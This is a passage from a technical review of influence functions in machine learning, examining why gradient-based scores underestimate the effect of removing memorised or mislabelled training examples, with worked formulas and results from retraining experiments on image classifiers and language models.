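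An estimate of the effect of removing a training example must still include that example's factor of $1-p$, whatever output it traces, because training followed the gradient of the loss. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024) compared gradients of the loss, the log-odds and the logit in a language model with 8 billion parameters, restoring the factor where necessary. They ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 factual prompts. They measured accuracy by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The three versions scored 0.295, 0.293 and 0.288. The scores are unsurprisingly similar, since multiplying the gradient of the log-odds by $1-p$ gives the gradient of the loss.

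### Confident tokens in a language model

A language model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The gradient of the text is the sum or average of the gradients of its tokens, and each token has its own factor $1-p$. Suppose the model predicts 95 tokens of a 100-token text with a probability of 0.99 and the other five with a probability of 0.1. The factors of the 95 confident tokens add up to $95 \times 0.01 = 0.95$, and those of the other five add up to $5 \times 0.9 = 4.5$. If the log-odds gradients are about equally long, those five tokens supply about 83 per cent of the combined length of the token gradients.

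Those five tokens may have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied. In an insecure programming answer, they could be arbitrary variable names, while the model has learned the insecure line so well that its tokens add little to the gradient. A text can therefore have a large overall gradient and still get a low influence score for the behaviour it taught.

TRAK originally multiplied the score of a whole text by one minus its average token probability, which gives confident and uncertain tokens the same weight. Chang and colleagues found that this factor has to apply to each token separately. In their experiments, applying it to the whole text lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.122 to 0.001.

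Yu and colleagues also dropped the factor from the gradients of the training texts. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on made-up facts, such as functions that always return a fixed value and rules that send objects to particular queues. The model could have learned these facts only from the training documents, so it was clear which documents an influence score should find. In one document that states a rule, the ordinary loss gave the highest scores to the names of irrelevant items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

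Averaging over all tokens also dilutes the relevant ones. In a harder test, Yu and colleagues taught a model each function with 50 documents and added irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the questions. The dot product of ordinary gradients recovered 1 per cent of the supporting documents. Averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document raised this to 30 per cent, and switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35 per cent. Doing both recovered all of them.

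Deleting one of 50 documents that teach the same fact may change very little, so a method that finds supporting documents does not necessarily estimate the effect of removing them. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a second test on an existing set of real-world facts, removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds gradients increased the resulting loss of accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK. For EK-FAC, switching gradients and using only ten tokens together increased it from 30 to 46 per cent. Choosing only the top tokens mattered much less here than on the made-up facts.

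These results support log-odds gradients for ranking, but the scores no longer estimate the size of an effect. Yu and colleagues combine these gradients with the Hessian of the ordinary loss. In the one-weight model at $w=10$, this combination predicts a change of about 20,000 without damping and about 100 with damping of 0.01, while the true change is 10. Log-odds gradients also give full weight to every confident token, including those that the model would have predicted anyway, so the comparison with the traced answer has to separate the relevant tokens from the rest.

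### Extrapolation and the end of training

The scores are wrongly low because the influence function extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal, and because it uses only gradients taken after training ends.

Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023), in *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization*, keep the remainder that the usual derivation discards, which makes the extrapolation explicit. In the one-weight model at $w=10$, the estimate is 0.91 and the remainder is 9.09. As in linear regression, most of the change comes from removing the last of the example's weight in training. Removing the first 99 per cent moves $w$ by only 4.1 of the 10. A second remainder appears when the output is a loss, because the loss is also a curved function of $w$. Multiplying the exact change of 10 by the slope of the loss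 at the end of training still predicts a rise of 0.00045 instead of 0.69.

The timing error concerns where one measures the gradient. If training had started from $w=0$, the first gradient would have been 0.5, about 11,000 times the final one.

Correcting one error does not correct the other. An undamped Newton step uses only information from the end of training, but it still gives the exact answer in the one-weight model because $1-p$ is small but not zero and the remaining curvature is known. A Newton step from the starting point $w=0$ uses a large gradient but predicts a change of 2, because the curvature is much higher there than later in training.

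In real networks, the best point in training to measure influence has to be found by experiment. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues got the most accurate scores after five passes through the data, although their default was 50. The same choice worked poorly for a larger image classifier. They call it counter-intuitive that more training can make the scores worse, and leave the cause open. Shrinking gradients are plausibly part of the cause, but the experiment did not separate their effect from that of other changes during training.

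## Tests that compare predicted and actual removal effects

The formulas for regression and the one-weight model show how an influence function can miss a memorised example. Finding out how far real models behave this way requires deleting examples, retraining, and comparing the actual change with the estimated one.

Memorisation is only one reason why predicted and actual removal effects might disagree. Training runs with different random seeds give different models, training may have stopped early, and the Hessian may be a poor approximation. An experimenter can reduce these errors by averaging over many retrained models, training to convergence, and computing the Hessian exactly. An error due to memorisation would remain, and it would be largest for examples that the model predicts well only because it trained on them.

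### Logistic regression on fixed features

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so every training run that finishes ends at the same model. Rubinstein and Hopkins used it to compare the ordinary influence function with their rescaled version, which divides each score by one minus the example's leverage. They represented each image, sound or text as a fixed list of numbers (features) and trained only a two-class classifier on top. For most tasks the features came from a pretrained neural network, and for the emails they were word counts.

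| Task | Features | Training examples | Features per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sound | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Truck or car | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Spam or genuine email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative film review | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the average leverage, so the average is tiny for the film reviews but could be close to 1 for the dogs and fish.

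In the main comparison, which covers the first five tasks, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data at a time, or up to 480 images in the two larger image tasks. They chose some groups at random and others for their similar features or high influence scores. After each removal they retrained the model and recorded the change in the predictions and loss on test examples. They also recorded the loss on the full training set, including the removed examples.

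The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removing a group of training examples. The rescaled version came close to the actual change in nearly every comparison and agreed with a full Newton step for the whole group, though it made visible errors on the sounds. The ordinary version underestimates because it extrapolates without accounting for the curvature that the removed examples contribute. Random seeds, early stopping and a crude Hessian cannot explain the error, because the training runs used a very strict stopping rule and the models were small enough to use the exact Hessian.

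On the cats-and-dogs data, the ordinary scores also ranked the groups in the wrong order. The ratio of estimated to actual effect varied with how a group was chosen, so a group with a higher estimated effect could have a smaller actual effect. The rescaled scores remained accurate on this data.

Two further experiments varied how freely the model could fit its data, and the ordinary influence function worked best on the models least able to memorise. With plenty of film reviews, the two scores were similar. As Rubinstein and Hopkins cut the number of reviews, the ordinary score became less accurate, while the rescaled one stayed much more accurate. In the experiment on dogs and fish, they varied the penalty on large weights instead, and the ordinary score was accurate only when the penalty was strong. A penalty supplies curvature that remains when an example is removed, so each example contributes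 a smaller share of the total curvature and has lower leverage. The penalty also stops the model from fitting unusual examples closely.

In the test closest to memorisation, Rubinstein and Hopkins took an image from a test set of trucks and cars, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training data. They then compared the predicted and actual changes in the model's log-odds for that image when it was removed from training. The ordinary score tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled score was much closer. They repeated this for a number of images but did not sort the results by how confidently the model had learned each wrong label, so the experiment doesn't show whether the error grows with that confidence.

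### Early results on deep networks

When Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks, their main success with a deep network was on one with only about 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a wider range of networks, from ones with a few neurons to ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier.

The smallest networks tested classified irises from measurements of the flowers, and their Hessians could be computed exactly. The measure of accuracy was the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, which is 1 when both put the examples in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For a network with one hidden layer of five neurons, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width rose from 8 neurons to 50, and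 it dropped considerably at a depth of eight layers.

Random seeds probably don't explain these results, because Basu and colleagues trained on all the data at every step and started each retraining run from the finished network. Error in approximating the Hessian also explains little. Replacing the exact Hessian with an iterative approximation only slightly lowered the correlation between predicted and actual effects, though the drop was larger in deeper networks.

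The effect of weight decay fits the memorisation account, because weight decay keeps a network from becoming fully confident in its training examples. But without weight decay the Hessian also had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the damping from that of closer fitting.

Basu and colleagues' choice of examples also limits what their tests can show about memorisation. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, they retrained without the 100 training images that had the highest influence scores. A memorised image whose score was wrongly close to zero would not be in this group. They also tested 100 images from the 30th percentile of scores, where such images could appear, but a low score doesn't distinguish a memorised image from one with no effect.

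Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet even retraining gave noisy measurements of the removal effect, partly because of how the model trained and converged. A low correlation between predicted and measured effects on such a network may therefore come from noise in the measurement as well as error in the prediction.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Two years later, Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions in deep networks accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They went from ordinary retraining to the influence function in five steps and measured how far the network's outputs moved at each one:

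1. Start the retraining from the finished network instead of from its original starting parameters.
2. Penalise movement away from the finished parameters, as damping does.
3. Replace the training loss with one that the finished network already minimises, so that extra training alone changes nothing.
4. Replace the network and the loss with simpler approximations around the current parameters.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately.

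The first three steps accounted for most of the disagreement in image classifiers, an image-compressing network, small regression networks and a two-layer language model. Errors from the last two steps, including the error from approximating the inverse Hessian, were usually at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues also explain why Koh and Liang had found one iterative method for the inverse Hessian more accurate than another. The software used different damping values for the two methods, so the methods were estimating different quantities.

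After the first three steps, what remains is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If $\theta_s$ stands for the finished parameters, the PBRF for removing example $z$ is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to their current values. The second pushes up the loss on $z$. The third, the damping penalty, keeps the parameters close to $\theta_s$.

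$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far a new output is from the old one. If the network's output for example $i$ was $y_s$ and is now $y$, then

$$D_i = L_i(y) - L_i(y_s) - \nabla L_i(y_s)^\top (y-y_s).$$

This quantity is zero when the output hasn't changed. For a loss of half the squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two outputs. For cross-entropy loss, minimising this quantity is equivalent to training on the finished network's predicted probabilities instead of the original labels.

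Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three kinds of actual change in test loss, for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | -0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
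| VGG13 | -0.07 | -0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | -0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network was retrained once for each of 20 randomly chosen training examples, with only that example removed. With 20 points, correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction can easily arise by chance. Removing one ordinary digit also changes very little, and one run per deletion is too few to separate such a small effect from noise. The near-zero figures in the first column therefore show that the estimates did not predict the outcome of a single retraining run. They are weaker evidence of how well the estimates would predict an average over many runs.

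The high correlations in the last column are harder to attribute to chance and support the claim that influence functions track the PBRF. Bae and colleagues argue that this is often good enough, because many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need the exact effect of retraining. They also note that when a network has not converged, retraining mixes the effect of the deletion with that of extra training, which makes the deletion's effect harder to isolate. The effect of extra training was the largest source of disagreement in their small language model.

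### Unlearning an example the network has fitted

The definition of the PBRF shows what happens to a memorised example. The sum in the first term still includes $z$, so the loss $L(z,\theta)$ appears there with a plus sign and in the second term with a minus sign. The two cancel. Apart from a constant, the only trace of $z$ is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(y_s)^\top (y-y_s),$$

where the outputs and the loss are those for $z$. This is a push away from the label, and its strength is the slope of the loss at the current output. If the network fits $z$ exactly, the slope is zero and there is no push. The remaining terms are smallest when nothing changes, so the PBRF leaves the parameters where they are.

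The influence function also predicts no change in this case, so it agrees perfectly with the PBRF. Yet a network never trained on $z$ might give a completely different answer for it. Agreement with the PBRF is therefore not evidence that influence scores can detect memorised examples, because the PBRF misses them too.

Retraining from the finished network can miss memorised examples for the same reason. In the earlier case, two examples have a similarity of 0.9 and targets of 10 and 0, and the model fits both exactly. If we delete the first and continue training, the second example's loss is already zero, so the model does not change. The prediction for the first example stays at 10 because continued training does not undo the updates that example caused earlier. Retraining from scratch would bring the prediction to 0.

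Weight decay would eventually undo the changes that a deleted example made to the weights, but this may take a very long time. In the one-weight model at $w=10$, deleting the only example leaves just weight decay, which pulls the weight weakly towards zero. After 10,000 gradient steps of size 1, the weight is still about 9.6, and it takes about 150,000 steps to halve. Retraining from the start without the example never raises the weight.

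In Bae and colleagues' breakdown, this error would appear mainly in the first step, the switch to retraining from the finished network. They found that this step contributed a large part of the disagreement, as expected if memorisation were a cause. But the step also includes any other difference between the solutions the two training runs reach. Their breakdown averages the change in output over the whole training set, so it is little guide to how the network's prediction on the deleted example changes. It also does not group the 20 deletions by how closely the network had fitted the deleted examples.

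### Predictions that fade during further training

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines another possible source of error, which is how a small change in the data grows or shrinks during training. The paper first proves that influence functions do not need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible at the point where training ended, a slightly reweighted loss has a solution nearby, and the influence function gives the direction towards it. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that solution.

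They therefore follow the training path itself. Let $d_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as one increases the weight of an example. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_t$ the example's gradient at that step and $H_t$ the Hessian, their result for gradient descent amounts to

$$d_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,d_t - \eta\, g_t.$$

Each training step adds to the example's effect on the parameters and also changes the effect left by earlier steps. In directions where the loss curves upwards, the earlier effect shrinks if the learning rate is small enough. In flat directions it persists, and where the curvature is negative it grows. Schioppa and colleagues note that methods that only add up gradients from several checkpoints ignore these changes to the earlier effect.

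Negative curvature can make the difference between two runs grow rapidly. In one of their image classifiers, the most negative curvature was about $-5$. If the curvature stayed at that value in some direction and the learning rate were 0.01, the difference in that direction would grow by 5 per cent per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. The influence function relies on the two runs staying close together, so its predictions would soon fail.

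Schioppa and colleagues prove a limit on how fast a training run on changed data can diverge from one on the original data, and report that real runs come close to this limit. In experiments with BERT, a language model, and ResNet image classifiers, influence predictions became less accurate as training on the changed data continued. This happened even when they removed all randomness from training, so different seeds cannot be the reason. They conclude that influence functions can predict the result of a limited amount of further training but not, in general, of full retraining. They use this to correct a model's mistakes with just a few training steps on influential examples.

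Their explanation depends on how far the training runs separate, which can happen even when an example is not memorised. But their formula also accounts for memorised examples. Such an example affects the final model mainly through its early updates, whose effects carry through all the later steps, and the gradient at the final checkpoint contains almost no information about those updates.

### Identifying known examples in language models

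Researchers often check whether influence scores pick out examples that ought to matter, instead of retraining a large language model once per example. Li, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using two models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned each model on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with varying numbers of harmless examples. They then gave the fine-tuned models other harmful requests and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was harmful.

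The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, because the Llama 2 model complied with about 90 per cent of harmful requests after training on the mixture and 0.5 per cent after training on harmless examples alone. When harmful examples made up half of the data, influence scores could be used to identify them with an accuracy of 92.5 to 95 per cent on Llama 2. When they made up only 8 per cent, the accuracy of the three influence methods fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 per cent. Random choice would have been right 8 per cent of the time, so the methods picked harmless examples more often than chance would. On Mistral, the methods did slightly better than chance, with an accuracy of 10 to 21 per cent.

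A simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the two texts and uses no gradients, was right at least 96 per cent of the time in each of these mixtures. It was also better at matching a grammar exercise to others of the same type and at finding examples that contained the same hidden trigger phrase. However, similar activations do not prove that one text caused the other, and searching for similar text suits tasks where the right answer is a text of the same kind.

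Li and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the poor results: the inverse Hessian is only approximate at this scale, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily change its behaviour. The third problem matters less for scores that include the gradient of a chosen output, because these exclude parameter changes that do not affect that output. But it still matters when the output is the loss on one fixed answer, because that loss can change without changing what the model would write.

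Small gradients would also explain why harmful examples scored below harmless ones, if the model had learned the 20 harmful answers especially well. The identification results do not show whether it had, because they do not separate the examples by how well the model fit them. They also do not measure the effect of removing a single example, which might be small because the other 19 would still train the model to comply.

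A method that approximates the inverse Hessian iteratively gave almost the same results as one that leaves the Hessian out, which suggests that a better Hessian would not have been enough. On Mistral, the two methods' accuracy figures were identical for every mixture of harmful and harmless data. Strong damping could explain this, because it makes the inverse Hessian nearly the same in all directions.

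### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, retrained four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They traced abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for 64,000 fine-tuning examples, then selected the 1,600 with scores most favourable to abstention and the 1,600 with scores least favourable to it. They deleted each group or doubled its weight, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

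If the scores were right, deleting the examples scored as favouring abstention would make the model abstain less, and doubling their weight would make it abstain more. But the actual effects were unstable, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were not consistently larger than the effects of doing the same to randomly chosen examples. Selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead did not produce a consistent pattern either.

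Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions but replaced their answers with either statements that the model could not answer or statements of willingness to help. This worked much better. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model abstained on 35 per cent of unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples as abstentions raised this to 39 per cent, rewriting the favourable examples raised it to 43 per cent, and rewriting the unfavourable ones raised it to 49 per cent.

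They found a similar contrast when they traced refusals of harmful requests in a model with 7 billion parameters. On one set of such requests, HarmBench, ordinary fine-tuning gave a safety score of 0.841, where higher is safer. The changes to the training data gave the following scores:

| Change to the selected examples | Selected as most favourable to refusal | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
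| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten as compliance | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the favourable examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones did, and doubling their weight lowered the score when it should have raised it. Rewriting the favourable examples as compliance had by far the largest effect. Rewriting them as refusals also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

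Rewriting an example's answer does not test the accuracy of an influence estimate, because the new answer has its own gradient, which does not depend on how well the model learned the old one. The result shows that influence scores can find questions related to a behaviour even when they fail to predict the effect of removing those questions. On the smallest model, rewriting examples selected by influence had larger and longer-lasting effects than rewriting examples selected by plain gradient similarity, TRAK or loss.

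The failure of deletion is weak evidence about memorisation. Luo and colleagues did not measure how well the model fitted the removed examples. They also trained for only one pass through the data, which gives the model less opportunity to memorise single examples than the hundreds of passes in the image experiments. Redundancy is at least as plausible an explanation, since the model may learn much the same behaviour from the other 62,400 examples. Fixing the data order removes one source of noise but does not show how much the results would vary between seeds.

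As a second check on rewriting, Luo and colleagues used Bayesian influence functions, a method that Kreer and colleagues proposed in 2026 and that needs no inverse Hessian. The method samples many slight variations of one checkpoint, favouring those with low training loss, and records each version's loss on a training example and on the behaviour of interest. The example gets a high score if the two losses tend to rise and fall together.

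This is closer to an ordinary influence function than it sounds. If both losses are nearly linear around the checkpoint and the training loss is nearly quadratic, the covariance of the two losses is proportional to

$$\nabla f^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

which is the damped influence function again. With the settings that Luo and colleagues used, $\lambda$ works out at 1, a hundred times the damping that Koh and Liang used. The covariance therefore has the same weakness as before, because it shrinks along with the example's gradient.

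Luo and colleagues instead report the correlation, which is the covariance divided by a measure of how much each loss varies. In the same approximation, the length of the example's gradient cancels out, so an example with a small gradient can still get a high score if the gradient points in the right direction. However, the score no longer estimates the size of an effect, and when the gradient is extremely small, it mainly depends on the curvature terms that the approximation ignores. At every checkpoint they tested, answers rewritten as abstentions had higher correlations with the target behaviour than the original answers did. That comparison is between answers with different content, so it doesn't show how well the correlations would predict the effect of deleting an example.

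## When scores still find memorised and mislabelled examples

Researchers regularly sort training data by self-influence to find wrong labels, and many of the mislabelled examples rank near the top. This is surprising because networks usually memorise mislabelled training images, which should leave their self-influence close to zero after training.

### Altered labels in handwritten digits

Bae and colleagues ran such a test alongside their work on the PBRF. They took about 6,000 images, a tenth of the MNIST set of handwritten digits, assigned random labels to 10 per cent of them, and trained a network with two hidden layers on the result. They then ranked all the images by self-influence to see how many altered labels someone would find by checking from the top of the list. With PBRF scores, checking the first 20 per cent of the list found over 80 per cent of the altered labels, and the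 influence function gave similar results. A forum post, *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, cites the same test as finding about 60 per cent within the first 10 per cent.

Both results are far better than checking at random. But a perfect ranking would put all 600 altered images in the first 10 per cent, and finding 60 per cent of them still misses about 240. The missed images could be the ones whose labels the network had learned best. The published results don't show whether they are, because they don't include the loss on the altered images.

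It is also unclear whether the network had memorised the wrong labels. Bae and colleagues trained the same kind of network for 1,000 passes in other experiments, but they don't state the number for this one. If the network still rejected some of the altered labels, those images would have a large loss and a large gradient, so gradient-based scores would find them easily even though the network hadn't memorised them. The test compares self-influence only with random order, so it can't show whether self-influence does better than sorting the images by their loss.

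### The condition for a correct ranking

Even if the network had learned every altered label, the ranking could still be right. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-(1-p)\nabla u$, where $p$ is the probability of the training label and $u$ its log-odds, so damped self-influence is

$$\frac{1}{n}(1-p)^2\,a, \qquad a = \nabla u^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla u.$$

The quantity $a$ is large when the example's log-odds are easy to move. A memorised example $m$ scores above an ordinary example $o$ when

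$$(1-p_m)\sqrt{a_m} > (1-p_o)\sqrt{a_o}.$$

Ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the scores. If two examples have the same $a$, the one with the higher loss has the higher self-influence. Suppose the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.999 on an altered image, and the right label a probability of 0.99999 on an ordinary one. Both gradients are tiny, but with equal $a$ the altered image scores 10,000 times as high. Unusual examples also tend to have a larger $a$, because few other examples add curvature in their gradient directions. This can place them first even if their loss is slightly lower, although heavy damping reduces the advantage.

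Training tends to produce the right order, because networks learn unusual examples more slowly. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, analyse a simplified two-class network in which each training step raises the log-odds of an isolated example by $c(1-p)$. The constant $c$ depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the example's gradient moves its own prediction. Late in training, the solution of this equation is approximately

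$$1-p \approx \frac{1}{ct},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps. Now suppose that ordinary images follow the same equation with a $c$ of 100 instead of 1, because many similar images push their predictions the same way. After 10,000 steps, $1-p$ is about 0.0001 for the isolated image and 0.000001 for an ordinary one. After a million steps, both values are 100 times smaller. The extra training has cut both self-influence scores by a factor of about 10,000, if $a$ stays the same, but has left their ratio unchanged. The scores can therefore be far too small to estimate removal effects and still rank the examples correctly.

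The ranking fails when the memorised examples reach a much lower loss than the rest. Repetition can cause this, since an example that appears 50 times in the data contributes to the parameter updates 50 times per pass.

Whether memorised examples stand out also depends on the ordinary data. A clearly written digit has one plausible label, so its loss can fall almost to zero without memorisation. Ordinary text can continue in many ways, so most models predict it with some uncertainty unless they have memorised it. If a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each token of a memorised text and 0.5 to each token of an ordinary text, $a$ would have to be about 250,000 times larger for a memorised token to score as high as an ordinary one. Success with mislabelled images is therefore weak evidence that self-influence will find memorised text in a language model.

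### Gradient sizes with and without batch normalisation

Doan and colleagues also measured gradients in trained networks, to study batch normalisation. This technique rescales a network's intermediate values to a standard spread within each batch of examples, then multiplies them by a learned factor. They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in whether they used batch normalisation, on four datasets with 1 or 5 per cent of the labels flipped. After training, they computed the length of the loss gradient for every training image.

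The mislabelled images had clearly longer gradients than the correctly labelled ones when the network used batch normalisation. Their gradients were shorter and harder to tell apart from the others without it, so a score based on gradient length would find the wrong labels more easily in a network with batch normalisation.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from the loss alone, since a better fit should mean shorter gradients. In the other experiments, networks with batch normalisation fitted flipped labels more accurately, and one small network's loss on these labels approached zero much sooner with batch normalisation. But the gradient's length also depends on how strongly the log-odds respond to the parameters, and batch normalisation can increase that response. On one dataset, Doan and colleagues compared examples with similar losses and found longer gradients in the network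 with batch normalisation. Their comparison averages over all of training, so it is only indirect evidence about gradients at the end.

Doan and colleagues use gradient length as a stand-in for influence, and interpret the short gradients in networks without batch normalisation as a sign of weaker memorisation. But gradients could also be short because a network has memorised the labels thoroughly. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a measure of memorisation that doesn't use gradients.

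In a second experiment, Doan and colleagues trained models on different subsets of the data, with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, and compared the predictions of models trained on a mislabelled image with those of models trained without it. The differences were consistently high with batch normalisation and more spread out without it. The networks with batch normalisation, which had longer final gradients, therefore also showed stronger memorisation. The experiments don't compare each image's gradient with the effect of removing that image, so they can't show whether gradient length identifies the most strongly memorised images within one network.

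### Unusual sentences in language tasks

Self-influence also finds unusual examples in natural data, where no labels have been artificially flipped. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on three classification tasks, including deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They ranked the training sentences by an influence function that estimates how much the probability the model gives to a sentence's label would fall if the model were trained without that sentence.

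The dataset also labels the phrases inside each sentence, which gives a rough measure of how typical the sentence is. On average, 23 per cent of the phrases in negative sentences were positive, compared with 36 per cent in the highest-scoring tenth of those sentences and 15 per cent in the lowest-scoring tenth. Among positive sentences, those with the highest scores had the smallest share of positive phrases. On all three tasks, retraining without the top-scoring examples lowered test accuracy markedly more than retraining without random ones.

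The scores imply very small effects. The highest score among the negative sentences was 14.83, for a review that praises a film's premise before attacking its screenplay. Dividing this score by the number of training sentences, 6,920, gives a predicted fall in probability of about 0.002 if the sentence is deleted. If the model had memorised the sentence, the real fall could be hundreds of times larger. Zheng and Jiang did not retrain the model with individual sentences removed, so the actual figure is unknown, but their ranking still found unusual sentences despite the tiny predicted effects.

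Many other sentences had a score of 0.00. The examples Zheng and Jiang print are mostly plain and typical, such as "A mess" for a negative review. A perfectly memorised sentence would also score 0.00, and a few of these among hundreds of typical sentences would hardly change the averages. The model may have memorised few sentences perfectly, because Zheng and Jiang trained only the last two of its six layers and the final classifier, which probably limited how closely it could fit unusual sentences.

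### Whether the scores need two peaks

Kim, Kim and Yang (2023), in *GEX*, argue that the usual scores are badly suited to finding mislabelled data because of how the scores are distributed, not because gradients are small. If one retrains without each example in turn, the removal effects may form two groups, a large one near zero for correct labels and a smaller one at high values for wrong labels. Self-influence, however, is quadratic in the gradient. They prove that if the gradients across a dataset follow a stable distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian, any such quadratic score has a single-peaked distribution, so the two groups would merge.

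Their evidence for the assumption is weak. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with 10 per cent of the labels corrupted, projected the gradients onto five random directions, and tested whether the results were Gaussian. They take p-values of about zero as support, but in a standard normality test a low p-value is evidence against a Gaussian distribution. The proof also covers some heavier-tailed distributions, so its conclusion could still hold despite the failed test.

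Even if the scores have only one peak, they can still rank well. A ranking only needs mislabelled examples to lie further to the right than the others, with or without a gap between the groups. The results on the corrupted digits show how far apart single-peaked scores can be:

| Score | What it uses | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnoldi | Final gradients and the Hessian's directions of highest curvature | 0.69 | 0.19 |
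| TracInRP | Compressed gradients from several checkpoints, without the Hessian | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| GEX | Changes in loss at parameters near the final ones | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

TracInRP ranks a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one 97 per cent of the time, although it is quadratic in the gradients. Average precision is lower when correctly labelled images are among the highest scoring, and a random order would give an average precision of about 0.10.

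Arnoldi uses only final gradients, while TracInRP also uses earlier ones. But Arnoldi also discards the directions of low curvature, where an isolated example has most of its effect, so its poor result does not establish that final gradients are too small to be useful. A smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that discarding these directions matters a great deal. They trained a network on two rings of points, one for each class, with ten unusual points added at the centre. The ordinary influence function with strong damping separated the unusual points from the rest with an AUC of 0.995, but the AUC fell to 0.72 when the function used only the 50 directions of highest curvature. Both versions used gradients from the finished network.

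GEX avoids the final gradient by continuing to train the finished network for a while, saving several checkpoints, and recording how much the loss on each example changes at each checkpoint. An example's self-influence is the average of its squared changes. This prevents the error seen in the one-weight model, where the slope of the loss at the end of training predicted far too small a rise. A finished network can therefore still contain information about a memorised example that is barely reflected in its gradient. Because the score averages squared loss changes, it ranks examples but does not estimate the effect of removing them.

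### Near-copies and correctly small scores

Some examples correctly score near zero because removing them would change very little. This can happen even when the model can recite the text, if near-copies of it remain in the training data.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used retraining to measure each record's average removal effect on itself and on every other record. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on a dataset of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 were 100 questions in five versions each, one with the real answer and four with a single token of the answer replaced. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the records, and compared the losses of models that had seen a record with those of models that had not, much as Feldman and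 Zhang did with images.

| Average per record | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss when the record is left out | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the real one (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Leaving out a record with near-copies had about a third of the effect of leaving out a unique one, yet the models reproduced the answer in the record with near-copies far more closely. If memorisation is defined by the effect of removal, the models had memorised such records less. The effect of leaving one out would probably be even smaller in a model trained on the whole dataset, which contains all four other versions, because the random halves contained only two of them on average.

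The last row of the table shows how to detect the problem. For a unique record, the record itself was by far the most influential example. When a record had near-copies, they had almost as much influence as the record itself. Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

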